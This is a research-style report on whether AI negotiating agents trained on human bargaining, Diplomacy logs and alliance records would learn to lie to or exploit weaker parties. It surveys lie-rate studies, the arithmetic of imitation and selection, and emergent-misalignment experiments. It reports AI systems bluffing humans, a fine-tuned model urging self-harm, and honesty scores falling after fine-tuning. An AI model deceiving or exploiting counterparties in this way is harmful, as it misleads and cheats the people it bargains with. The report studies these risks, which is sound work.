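# Whether AI agents trained on records of human bargaining and strategy would learn to deceive and exploit weaker parties

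## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

An AI negotiating agent is a program that bargains on someone's behalf by making offers, answering counter-offers, and accepting a deal or walking away. Many such agents now run on language models, which learn from human writing that includes a great deal of haggling, diplomacy and double-dealing. Researchers have also trained narrower agents directly on logs of human negotiations and strategy games. People in those records lie and desert their allies, but they also keep promises they could have broken. Would an agent trained on such material deceive the people it deals with, and take advantage of those who have less to fall back on, know less or bargain badly? The answer depends on four linked steps.

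1. The records hold some mixture of honest and deceptive conduct.
2. A model that copies the records takes over part of that mixture, perhaps as a skill it can use on request, perhaps as a habit.
3. Training with rewards then makes some of the copied conduct more frequent and some of it rarer, and it can add conduct that nobody recorded.
4. The situation in which somebody deploys the agent makes deception profitable, or makes it a waste of effort.

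Showing that one link in the chain holds does not show that the next one does. Suppose that one recorded buyer in twenty invented a rival offer. An agent that copied those buyers perfectly would invent one about one time in twenty, in roughly the same circumstances, which is much milder than lying whenever a lie would help. Reward could push the agent toward lying whenever it helps, but only if lies increased its reward against the opponents it met in training. And an agent that has learned to lie may end up in a market where the other side checks every claim.

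Finding that agents do not learn to deceive and exploit weaker parties from human records would not settle much either. Agents can learn to bluff from reward alone, and an agent that behaved well among equals may behave differently with someone who cannot check anything it says.

### What a bargain divides

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a study of language models haggling over groceries, introduces the economics with a bag of rice. The seller could sell it on the open market for $1.00, and the buyer could buy the same rice there for $2.00. These market deals are their outside options, meaning what each gets if they don't reach an agreement. The outside options determine each side's reservation price, the worst price it would accept, which is $1.00 for the seller and $2.00 for the buyer. The $1.00 difference is the surplus, the total gain from a deal. Any price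 between the two limits leaves both better off than no deal, so they are bargaining over how to divide the surplus.

A standard answer comes from Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, a paper of 1950. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, restates the set-up as a set of feasible agreements, each giving a utility to both players, plus a "status quo" point that gives their utilities without a deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains over that point. For the rice, at price p, the product is

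(2.00 − p) × (p − 1.00).

The product of the two gains peaks at p = 1.50, halfway between the two limits, where each side gains 0.50 and the product is 0.25. At 1.20 the buyer would gain 0.80 and the seller 0.20, for a product of 0.16. When both sides value money linearly, the solution is the average of the two reservation prices.

Nash justified multiplying the parties' gains by showing that the product rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms: it treats interchangeable parties alike, leaves no gain unused, gives the same answer whatever units measure the utilities, and does not change its answer when agreements it would not have picked are removed. Roth showed that replacing the second axiom with individual rationality (roughly, that each party gains from the deal) gives the same result. The even split is a benchmark rather than a forecast of what real bargainers do, and Miceli-Barone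 and colleagues measure how far language models stray from it under unequal information.

If the buyer has a real rival offer at 1.40, she will no longer pay more than that, so her reservation price drops from 2.00 to 1.40. The even split then drops to 1.20, the average of 1.00 and 1.40. If she invents the offer and the seller believes her, he uses the same two limits and also settles at 1.20.

Using a real offer is leverage, while inventing one is deception. Both lead to the same price, but the gain from the deal is divided differently. With the real offer, the deal adds only 0.40 to what the parties could have had elsewhere, and each gets 0.20 of that. With the invented offer, the deal still adds 1.00, and the buyer takes 0.80 of it. The seller gets 0.20 in both cases, but in the second an even split of the true surplus would have given him 0.30 more.

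An agent could learn to seek real rival offers without learning to invent them, or the reverse. Either tactic could get it a better price, so a log of closing prices is poor evidence of deception unless it also records each side's private limit and which offers existed.

Leverage can also be very unequal even when both sides tell the truth. A buyer who can come back tomorrow loses little if the talks fail, while a seller who owes rent tonight may lose a lot. This gap is called asymmetric leverage. It differs from a gap in information (the seller cannot find out whether the 1.40 offer exists) and a gap in skill (the seller has never haggled before). An agent could exploit any of the three.

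### Lies, feints and broken promises

Deception is causing another party to hold a false belief for one's own advantage, through a false statement or a misleading omission or framing. Five narrower terms are related to deception, and some of them overlap. Three (broken commitment, betrayal and manipulation) can occur without it.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the rice market |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | A statement its maker holds to be false, made in order to be believed | With no other offer in hand, the buyer tells the seller that the next stall asks 1.40 |
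| Feint | A show of interest or intention meant to draw the other side into a mistaken response | The buyer haggles hard over lentils she does not want, then "gives them up" in return for cheaper rice |
| Broken commitment | A stated promise that its maker does not carry out, sincere or not | The buyer gets a discount by promising to return for ten more bags, and stays away |
| Betrayal | A broken commitment that harms a party who relied on it, usually an ally | Two buyers agree to order together for a bulk price; one makes a private deal and leaves the other to pay in full |
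| Manipulation | Influence through deception, pressure or a known weakness instead of reasons the other party would accept | The buyer knows that the seller dreads carrying stock home, and keeps playing on that fear |

This report uses the traditional definition of lying from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in which a person lies by telling someone something they believe is false, intending that it be believed. A person can deceive without making any statement, as the buyer does by fussing over lentils, or a general does by marching troops towards the wrong hill. A person can also deceive by saying something true, which philosophers call paltering. If the next stall sold rice at 1.40 last week but has since run out, the buyer can accurately report last week's price and let the seller draw the wrong conclusion.

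Silence is harder to classify. A buyer who keeps her limit to herself leaves the seller ignorant but not mistaken, and many philosophers would not call that deception. Miceli-Barone and colleagues build a similar distinction into their honesty scale, which assigns 0 to outright lies, 1 to misleading but technically true claims, and 2, the neutral midpoint, to withholding information without lying. Silence becomes deceptive when it sustains a false belief, as when a seller hears a customer praise the fresh harvest and does not mention that the sack is two years old.

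In *AI Deception*, a survey of cases, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) hold that an honest commitment requires the speaker to mean it when making it and then to act on it. The buyer who promised to return for ten bags deceived the seller if she never planned to come back. If she meant it but lost her job the next day and didn't return, she broke a commitment without deceiving anyone. Both cases look the same in a record that shows only the promise and the missing purchase, so a count of broken promises will overstate the number of lies.

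Manipulation has the least settled definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each family leaves out something that people ordinarily call manipulation. Nagging, for instance, is neither hidden nor a trick. The definition in the table stays close to Joel Rudinow's, which covers both deception and playing on a supposed weakness. Rudinow held that pressure is manipulative only when it targets a weakness that will leave the other person unable to resist. That qualification matters in bargaining, where pressure is common. A buyer who says "I have an offer at 1.40 and will take it" presses the seller hard, but if the statement is true, it also gives the seller a good reason to lower his price.

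All these definitions depend on what a speaker believes or intends, and it is unclear whether an AI system believes or intends anything. Park and colleagues avoid the problem by defining deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth, which an observer can check from behaviour. In experiments, the information researchers give a model can often stand in for belief as well. If they have told the model that its limit is 2.00 and it writes that it cannot pay more than 1.40, its message contradicts that information, whether or not the model believes anything.

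### The tolerated bluff

That last sentence, "I cannot pay more than 1.40", is probably the most common untruth in bargaining, and people mostly forgive it. Professional rules also allow for it. Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1* requires lawyers to be truthful towards others, but a comment to it notes that, by the accepted conventions of negotiation, people do not ordinarily take estimates of price, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* does not extend that tolerance to specific, verifiable false claims, such as a misstated cost figure. The invented offer from the next stall looks like a claim of that kind. So a lawyer might go unpunished for saying "1.40 is my limit" but face discipline for saying "the next stall asks 1.40", although either claim, if believed, brings the price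 of the rice down to 1.20.

The philosopher Thomas Carson argues that such a bluff may not even be a lie. He imagines two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits and each know that the other does too. Neither vouches for the truth of the figure he gives, so neither is lying under Carson's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it.

The argument is fair for hardened negotiators. If both sides completely discount a stated limit, the bluff leaves nobody with a false belief, but it doesn't change the price either. When a false limit does win a better price, it is usually because the other side at least partly believed it. That is deception by the definition above, whether or not people tolerate the practice.

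A second reason for counting it is that Carson's excuse requires both parties to know the convention, and the weaker party in a bargain often doesn't. A first-time seller who hears "1.40 is the most I can pay" may well believe it. An agent that learned the bluff from professionals bluffing one another would be using it on someone who never agreed to the convention.

### How the agents learn

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model. The model learns to predict each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text from what comes before it. Negotiation transcripts make up a tiny part of this text, but novels, memoirs, history books and advice columns also describe how people bargain and cheat.

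Imitation learning applies the same idea to recorded situations. Given the state of a negotiation or a game, the model learns to predict what the person said or did next. If π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to act a in situation s, training adjusts the model to minimize the sum of −log π(a | s) over all recorded acts. Each recorded act counts once in that sum, whether it was a lie or a kept promise, and whether or not it worked. The designers can change the result by choosing which records to include or by labelling them, say by the skill of the player.

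Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the agent on a score instead of the record. The agent acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high rewards. For the rice buyer, the reward might be 2.00 − p, her gain from the deal. If she invents an offer and the seller believes it, she earns 0.80, compared with 0.50 from an honest even split, and the reward ignores how she got the extra 0.30. If the seller catches her and walks away, she earns nothing. Whether she learns to lie or to bargain honestly therefore depends heavily on the sellers she faces during training.

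In self-play, the agent practises against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does. This method needs no human records. Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, learned this way, and Park and colleagues list it among their examples of AI deception because it bluffed human players into folding. A trick that works early in self-play may stop working once the copies learn to ignore it, but it may still work against people, because they do not bargain the way the copies do.

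Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant with set habits and rules. Developers give it sample answers to copy, then have people or other models rate its replies, often against written principles that include honesty, and reward the replies that rate well. This is copying and reward again, but with approval as the target rather than profit. The order matters because a company may then train the assistant further on the prices it obtains.

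### The rules of Diplomacy

Much of the evidence comes from *Diplomacy*, a board game first sold in 1959 and set in Europe before the First World War. It has no dice, and players mainly talk. The rulebook from Renegade Game Studios recommends seven players, each running one of the Great Powers.

Before each round of moves the players negotiate, usually in private and in pairs. They may promise anything, but no promise is binding. Then they all secretly write orders for their armies and fleets. The orders take effect at once, so nobody can wait to see whether an ally keeps a promise. Every unit is equally strong, and an attack on a defended province succeeds only if it has more support than the defence. Players start with three or four units each, so they can rarely get far without support from another player's units.

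A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 "supply centres", the provinces that let their owner keep units on the board, so two allies cannot both reach 18. Twelve centres start out neutral, and players usually take them within the first few moves. After that, a player can gain a centre only by taking it from another player. When a player has grown large beside a loyal ally, the nearest remaining centres often belong to that ally, so an outright win usually requires turning on a partner at some point. The surviving players can also agree to share a draw, and around half of all games end that way.

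*Diplomacy* is useful to researchers because the record of each game includes both the players' messages and their orders. If France promises to support England into Belgium and then writes a different order, researchers can count the broken promise. This is one reason Cicero, an agent trained on 40,000 recorded negotiation games, drew attention. But *Diplomacy* players, much like Carson's hardened negotiators, start out knowing that anyone may betray them, and late in the game there is no surplus to share. In the rice market, both sides can gain, and the seller has not agreed to be deceived.

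## What human records of bargaining and strategy contain

### Lies that the liars marked

A *Diplomacy* log shows which promises a player broke, but not whether the player meant them at the time. To find that out, Peskov and colleagues had the players in twelve complete games mark the messages they sent as truths or lies, and also mark the messages they received that they thought were lies (*It Takes Two to Lie*, 2020). The instructions, as quoted in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), described lying as saying what one knows to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener, which is very close to the traditional philosophical definition.

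The twelve games produced 17,289 private messages. According to *PU-Lie* (2025), a paper on automatic lie detection that uses the same data, about 4.5% of them were deceptive. That is a low rate for a game in which promises aren't binding and everyone expects betrayal. It amounts to about 780 lies, or 65 a game. Each of the seven players in a game sent about 200 messages on average and lied in about nine of them.

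The rate depends heavily on which messages go into the denominator, though. Many are greetings or small talk, which contain nothing to lie about. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a study of how to detect deceptive offers, sorts the lies by type and puts "deceptive moves", the type most relevant to the study, at under 1.7% of all messages, so well over half of the lies must have been of other kinds. In one of these, Italy assures another player that all of Italy's messages that game have been true. No order on the board directly contradicts that claim, so a researcher who only compared promises with moves could easily miss the lie.

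Lies are also much more common in some parts of the data. Experts had written out in logical form what the players were negotiating in 344 of the messages, and 59 of those (17%) were lies. *Should I Trust You?* selected these messages to train a detector, so they aren't a fair sample of all bargaining talk. Its test set of 1,000 other messages contained 80 lies (8%). The lie rate for the same twelve games is therefore 4.5%, 8% or 17%, depending on which messages are counted.

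The rate of lies per message also understates their effect. A player can tell the truth for ten turns and then lie in the one message that determines which border an ally leaves open, and the ally believes the lie in large part because of the earlier honesty.

Players' own labels miss some deception. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* notes that some top *Diplomacy* players deceive on purpose without ever saying anything untrue, so a count of marked lies would score them as perfectly honest. The same paper describes a player who breaks a promise and then claims to have typed the order wrong. The apology is a lie, whatever the player intended when making the promise. Some messages also have no label, and *PU-Lie* treats these as a mixture of lies and truths instead of assuming they are honest. Because of these gaps, 4.5% looks like a lower bound on deception in the twelve games.

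### Betrayals read from the orders

Twelve games are very few compared with the 40,000 used to train Cicero. In larger collections without lie labels, researchers have to infer from the moves who betrayed whom. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) did this in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* for 249 games with 145,000 messages from two online platforms. They relied on orders to support another player's unit, which are unmistakable acts of help.

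Two players counted as stable friends if each had helped the other in at least two consecutive acts of support, the friendship had lasted at least three seasons (rounds of talk and moves), and no more than five seasons had passed between friendly acts. A betrayal occurred when such a friendship ended in at least two hostile acts, such as invading the friend's territory or supporting the friend's enemy, and the betrayer was the player who committed the first hostile act.

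Friendships often failed, as one would expect in a game that two allies cannot both win outright. A friendship that had lasted two seasons had a 35% chance of ending, and even among pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more, the chance of betrayal was 23%. Enemies seldom made up, with a 7% chance after two seasons of conflict and a 5% chance after more than ten. Overall, friends were about five times as likely to become enemies as enemies were to become friends.

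In one exchange, Germany proposes that the two powers divide their neighbours between them. Austria calls the plan perfect, thanks its "Bruder", and promptly invades Germany. Niculae and colleagues wanted to know whether messages like Austria's contain signs of the coming betrayal. They paired each betrayal with the unbroken friendship most similar in how long it had lasted and how far the game had gone. They then compared only the messages sent before the last friendly act, while the victim still suspected nothing.

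The eventual betrayers wrote more cheerfully than players in lasting friendships and used fewer words about future plans than their victims did. They also seemed slightly politer, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.09). As the attack approached, the betrayers grew more cheerful but less polite, while the victims grew politer and made more requests. A player who talked more and more about what should happen "next" was at higher risk of betrayal. Phrases of opinion, accusation and suspicion did not differ significantly between friendships that ended in betrayal and those that lasted.

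These cues predict very little. A statistical model that used them to distinguish seasons before a betrayal from seasons in lasting friendships was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% by chance. A second model was applied only to friendships that ended in betrayal, to identify the last season before the break. It scored 0.31 on F1, which combines the share of flagged seasons that are correct with the share of real cases caught, and has a maximum of 1. Flagging every season would have scored about 0.25, since 14% of the seasons were the last before a break.

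Niculae and colleagues stress that their model did better than the victims, who performed at chance. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because, as the researchers themselves say, the humans score at chance because of how they built the dataset. It includes victims because the attack surprised them, so a player who sensed trouble and withdrew support in time would not appear as a victim.

Betrayers write almost the same way as loyal allies, and this similarity matters more for a learner. The study deliberately left out board positions, which probably explain most decisions to attack. A model trained only on the messages could learn to sound like an ally, but would learn little about when allies betray each other.

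The orders don't show what the betrayer intended, either. Austria may have meant its thanks and changed its mind an hour later, and the log would look the same.

How researchers selected the records also matters for training. In the dataset that Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2016) released, half of the sequences end in betrayal and half belong to lasting friendships. This balance is sensible for comparing the two, but a developer who treated the dataset as representative of ordinary play would be training an agent on records in which half of all friendships end with an attack.

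### Alliance promises in war

Since 1980, political scientists have estimated how often governments keep their military alliance promises in war, and their estimates range from under a quarter of the time to about three quarters. The range is this wide even though these promises should be comparatively easy to check, since governments write them down and a war then shows whether they kept them.

The earliest counts, by Sabrosky and by Siverson and King, recorded whether states joined their allies in war. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, instead compared each state's conduct with what its treaty required. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, used the same approach and extended the data to 2003. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) made the newest count, in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*,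 updating the data and trying several coding rules. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, explains how the older studies reached their figures.

| Count | Wars covered | Commitments honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | 23% |
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | 50% |
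| Chiba and colleagues | about two centuries | about two thirds |

Most of the jump from the 1980 figures to 74.5% comes from reading the treaties. Many alliances require only consultation or neutrality, or apply only to certain enemies or regions. The treaty of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), for example, limited American defence obligations to cases of communist aggression. When India attacked Pakistan, a fellow member, in 1971, the United States owed Pakistan no help under that treaty, though it did under a separate 1959 agreement. A researcher who ignores such limits can wrongly count an ally as having broken its promise. Some of these promises are also easier to keep than a promise to fight, because a state can honour a neutrality pact by staying out of the war.

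The later drop is related to the wars after 1945. For defence pacts alone, Storm gives Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's rate as 41.18%, or 42 of the 102 tests in their data. Storm also cites a rate of 13.95%, which appears to be the post-war figure because it matches 6 of the 43 tests after 1945. If so, states honoured their pacts in 36 of the 59 earlier tests, or 61%. Chiba and colleagues also find lower reliability after 1945, especially for alliances with many members, but they trace the drop in those alliances to a few closely related cases.

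With so few cases, the results depend heavily on whether one counts by ally or by alliance. Suppose an enemy attacks one member of a ten-member alliance, and eight of the other nine fight while one stays out. Counting by ally gives eight promises kept out of nine, but a strict count by alliance gives a violation. Chiba and colleagues therefore produce estimates at both levels.

The rules for what counts as help can also give odd results. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as having joined a war only if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or suffered at least 100 battle deaths, so they don't count smaller military aid. By this standard the United States has kept none of its alliance promises since 1945, but Storm finds only five occasions that tested these promises. Two of the five are the same conflict, the Football War of 1969 between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had committed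 to defend both countries, so fighting for either would have meant fighting an ally.

All these counts include only alliances that ended up in a war. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann define a war as a conflict between recognised states with at least 500 battle deaths within twelve months. This excludes the attacks of 11 September 2001, even though they led to the only activation of NATO's mutual defence clause. By Storm's figures, 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945 were tested by war, compared with only 19% of those active from 1945 to 2003.

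Storm infers that the counts probably make alliances look worse than they are, because an alliance that deters every attacker never enters the sample. This is plausible, but the sample is skewed in other ways too. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* reports that challengers are especially likely to pick disputes with unreliable alliances, but that those disputes are the least likely to escalate. The first tendency would raise the share of unreliable allies in the war record and the second would lower it, so the net bias could go either way.

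Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, examined alliance commitments between 1816 and 1944 and found that states had honoured about three quarters of them. The strong predictors of a violation were changes after signing, either in a state's power or in how it made policy. A government that grows much stronger may no longer need the ally, and a new regime may never have wanted it. Neither case requires anyone to have lied when signing. Most of these violations probably involved no deception, although a treaty's text could not show whether they did.

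Nondemocratic states and major powers also broke their treaties more often. Leeds had predicted this, reasoning that such states lose less by going back on their word. For major powers, this resembles a bargain in which one party has more leverage because it has much less to lose. But the finding doesn't show that strong states mostly desert weak ones, since a major power can also abandon another major power. It covers wars before 1945, and Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's newer data would be a poor check on it because major powers rarely appear in their tests.

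### How the gaps would bias a learner

Transcripts record what people said but seldom what they knew. Suppose that in a hundred rice purchases, fifteen buyers have a rival offer and mention it, and five of the other 85 make one up. A model trained on the transcripts would be given twenty mentions of a rival offer, with nothing in the text to distinguish the five false claims from the fifteen true ones.

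If a developer then uses the model to bargain for buyers who have no rival offer, it will claim one about 20% of the time. The people in the transcripts who had no offer claimed one only 6% of the time. The model's rate is higher because the transcripts didn't record whether a buyer had a rival offer, which is the fact that restrained most of the people without one. The model didn't learn a preference for lying. If each transcript had listed the buyer's real offers, the same training could have brought the rate down to 6%.

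Developers could delete lies before training, but lies are hard to find. When 4.5% of messages are lies, a detector that labels every message honest is right 95.5% of the time and catches no lies. The weak cues in Niculae and colleagues' data suggest that a better filter would still miss many betrayers' messages. Undetected lies therefore stay in the training data, and a model trained to imitate that data learns to reproduce them.

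In ordinary records, a lie is usually visible only when it fails. Suppose a buyer invents a rival offer. If the seller catches her, the transcript contains an accusation and perhaps a lost sale. If the seller believes her, the transcript looks the same as one in which the offer was real and the buyer got a good price. A model that learned about lying only from the lies that were caught would learn that lies are rare and tend to backfire. That should make it more honest, but it would also be too trusting of what others tell it. The successful lies are also in the data, where they look like normal bargaining, and a developer who kept only the transcripts with the best prices would keep many of them.

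Treaty archives can lead a model to trust alliances too much or too little. The largest collection of alliance agreements, the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions dataset, lists 265 defence alliances formed between 1816 and 2003. A model trained only on the texts would learn from 265 promises and no breaches, and would come to treat written commitments as safer than they are. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data on war outcomes would add 60 failures in 102 wartime tests of alliances. The training data would still not include the years in which a credible alliance kept the peace, so the model might come to expect desertion as the normal case.

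The texts also contain many narrow promises, like the American one in SEATO. A model could learn from them to draft a commitment that covers less than the other side thinks it does. Whether that is careful drafting or deliberately misleading depends on what the drafter wanted the other side to believe, and the treaty doesn't record that.

Written history and literature favour dramatic betrayals over alliances that held for decades without incident. Science News' *A few key signs betray betrayal*, an article on Niculae and colleagues' work, opens with Clytemnestra, who arranged the murder of her husband Agamemnon, and with Dante, who put traitors in the lowest circle of hell. Betrayal will be far more common in the books a language model learns from than in people's lives, so the model should overestimate how often it happens. Stories do supply some things that game logs lack, such as the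 consequences of a betrayal and the motive for it, which in Clytemnestra's case was that Agamemnon had killed their daughter.

Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, a researcher on the *Diplomacy* study, told Science News that data on real betrayals is very hard to find, which is why a game with frequent betrayals looked like a good stand-in. It's still unclear whether the game's patterns hold elsewhere. The players all accept the risk of betrayal beforehand, so their messages rarely need to mention it. If a model were trained on those messages without the rules, its data would show people deceiving their partners and continuing to play, with little sign that everyone had accepted the risk.

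## What copying the records teaches

### A copy lies where people lied

The imitation objective, which is to make the recorded messages as probable as possible in their contexts, also settles how often a copy lies. Suppose that people in one kind of situation sent n messages, k of them lies, and that the model lies in that situation with probability q. Leaving aside the exact wording, the log-probability it gives to those messages is

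k log q + (n − k) log(1 − q),

which is highest at q = k/n. The model therefore does best by lying exactly as often as people did in that situation. If it never lied, log q would fall without limit, and a single recorded lie would ruin its score. If it lied whenever a lie would pay, it would lose points on every honest message from someone who could have gained by lying.

An agent trained to copy the records learns how often people lied in each situation, so the average rate of lying can be a poor guide to what it will do. Suppose a strategy game produces 10,000 messages, and 500 of them (5%) are lies. Players sent 1,000 of the messages just before attacking the recipient, and 300 of those (30%) are lies. The other 9,000 messages contain the remaining 200 lies, or about 2%. An accurate copy would lie 30% of the time before an attack and about 2% of the time otherwise. If a developer gives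 it a role in which it is always about to attack somebody, it will lie six times as often as the average player, even though it learned only what was in the records.

This assumes that the model can predict the attack. If nothing in the transcripts indicates that an attack is coming, the model will lie 5% of the time in all situations, much as the model of the rice buyers claimed rival offers at the same rate whether or not it had any.

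How often the copy lies also depends on how it picks a message. If it draws messages in proportion to their probabilities, 30% of its messages before an attack would be lies, as in the records. If it always picked the more likely of an honest message and a lie, it would never lie before an attack, because 70% of the recorded messages there were honest. But it would lie every time in a situation where people lied 60% of the time.

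### Keeping only the winners' records

A developer who wants a good negotiator may keep only the records of players who did well. In the invented game, suppose the developer keeps only messages from turns in which the sender gained territory. Attackers gain territory more often, so this might keep half of the messages sent before attacks and a fifth of the rest. Of the 2,300 messages left, 190 are lies, so the share of lies rises from 5% to 8%, even if lying did not help players gain territory. A model trained on these messages that can tell when an attack is coming would still lie 30% of the time before one, the same rate as if it had learned from all the records.

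Selection changes how often the copy lies before attacks only if liars and honest attackers succeed at different rates. If 60% of the 300 lies sent before an attack came with a gain, compared with 40% of the 700 honest messages, the developer would keep 180 lies and 280 honest messages, and the copy would lie 39% of the time. Selection multiplies the odds of a lie (here 3 to 7) by the ratio of the two success rates (here 1.5). If only 30% of the lies came with a gain, the copy would lie 24% of the time.

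The developer could also let the copy play, keep its successful turns and train on those. If the success rates stayed the same, each round would multiply the odds of deception by 1.5, raising its rate to 49% and then 59%. Repeating this process is close to reinforcement learning, even though each round only involves copying. Developers can also select for honesty, as Cicero's makers did when they trained it on a "truthful" subset of messages, but they need a way to recognise lies.

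### Lies and changes of mind

Records seldom show whether a player who broke a promise had meant it, so an agent trained to copy them can't learn to tell lies from changes of mind. Suppose players broke 20 of 100 promises to support an ally, and that ten of the 20 were lies and ten were changes of mind. An agent that copied both the messages and the orders would also break about 20, but it couldn't learn which ten of the players' broken promises were sincere. With the same training data, whether its own broken promises are lies depends on whether its developers have it choose its orders before or after it writes its messages. If it chooses its orders first, all of its broken promises contradict a plan it has already made, so all of them are lies, though only half of the players' were. If it writes its messages first, none of them contradicts an existing plan, though the ally loses the same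 territory.

### Training models on successful talk

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) trained models on the messages of *Diplomacy* players who were gaining territory. The records came from 4,000 games on the website webDiplomacy. The site's administrator had picked games with several experienced players who met minimum standards for rating, reliability and wins, so the records were skewed towards skilled players even before the researchers selected any messages.

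The researchers used a language model to label the messages for eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising, sharing personal thoughts, paying compliments and offering reassurance. To check the model's labelling, three of the researchers labelled 128 messages from another *Diplomacy* dataset. The model's labels matched theirs moderately well on average, and better than crowd workers' labels did.

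All eight tactics correlated with the number of supply centres a player gained that year, from 0.13 for personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves. Even the strongest of these weak correlations accounts for less than 6% of the variation in gains. Much of the effect may come from how much players write, because those who write more use more of every tactic. When Li and colleagues controlled for message length, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with gains. Apologies and compliments had almost no association with gains or losses, and the other four tactics were associated with losses.

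The researchers then kept only the turns in which players had gained centres, which left 18,420 turns of dialogue, and trained three existing models further on them (a process called fine-tuning). They had the models write replies in recorded game situations and compared the mix of tactics with what people had used. All three moved closer to the human mix, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. The model that started furthest away moved most, but only by 2.2% on one measure of distance, compared with 0.7% for the model that started closest. Word choice changed less consistently, and the largest model moved slightly further from human usage in two of the three groups of words the researchers tracked.

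None of the eight tactics is deception. A sincere compliment and one meant to lull an ally both count as compliments, and Niculae and colleagues found that players about to betray a friend wrote more cheerfully than loyal ones. A model that has learned to build rapport like a successful player may therefore have learned it from loyal allies, from betrayers or from both. The training examples paired a partner's message with the player's reply but left out the orders the player then wrote, so, as in the invented game, a model trained on them cannot easily learn to lie more before an attack. The researchers never had the tuned models play a game, so nobody knows whether they would have kept their promises.

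*Deal or No Deal?* (2017) tested two negotiators on people and found that the one trained only to copy human dialogues was a softer bargainer than the one trained to score points. Its talks lasted 5.3 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for the other, and people walked away from it less often.

### Whether bad examples spread

A transcript could teach a model a skill, such as how to word a convincing promise, or a disposition, such as a readiness to break promises in general. Research on emergent misalignment provides evidence that narrow training can change dispositions, since fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad conduct makes it behave badly elsewhere. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on computer code with security holes. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then told users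 to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, in conversations unrelated to programming.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control with almost the same code, presented as material for a security course. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared in this control. This suggests that whether misbehaviour spreads depends on what the examples imply about their author's purpose. *Diplomacy* could work the same way. When the training data includes the rules of the game, a lie is a legitimate move, like insecure code in a lesson. Without the rules, the same lie looks like cheating a friend, and might do more to make a model dishonest elsewhere. This is a guess by analogy, but a developer could test it cheaply by training one model with the rules and one without.

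Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on honesty directly in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They fine-tuned small open models on correct and incorrect versions of code, mathematics and medical advice. They then used a test called MASK, which asks a model a plain question and then pressures it to give a different answer. On one part of the test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9 for honesty after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on incorrect mathematics. For medical advice, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. However, incorrect mathematics did not lower honesty on every part of the test.

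Human bargaining records are mostly honest, so the more relevant experiments are those in which Hu and colleagues mixed some bad medical advice into ordinary training data. When bad examples made up 1% of the mixture, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MASK honesty test fell by a quarter and Llama's fell by 8%. But on a second test, which checks whether a model's answer contradicts its own reasoning, Llama's deception rate did not rise steadily with the share of bad advice. It was 25.7% after training on ordinary data alone, 21.1% with 5% bad advice, 30.6% with 30%, and 26.7% with 50%. The MASK results suggest that a small share of bad examples can make a model less honest, but the second test makes it hard to say how much.

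Domingues and colleagues made a broader comparison, with eight open models and thirteen datasets. For twelve of the datasets they also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers, and this control caused almost no misbehaviour. Their scores express a change as a share of the room left for a model to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

Deception rose in all eight models, and in nine of the thirteen datasets it rose more than any other behaviour. In Gemma-4-31B, the average score over eight kinds of misbehaviour was only 0.079, but the score for deception was 0.425. The models already deceived at rates between 46% and 70% on these test questions, so the scores can make the changes look larger than they were. For a model that started at 60%, a score of 0.425 would mean a rise to 77%. In Qwen3.8-27B, deception hardly changed (0.005), perhaps because the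 fine-tuning method reaches less of that model's unusual architecture. The researchers trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a test closer to commerce. After the larger Llama-3.3-70B was fine-tuned on risky financial data, its honesty score on MASK fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

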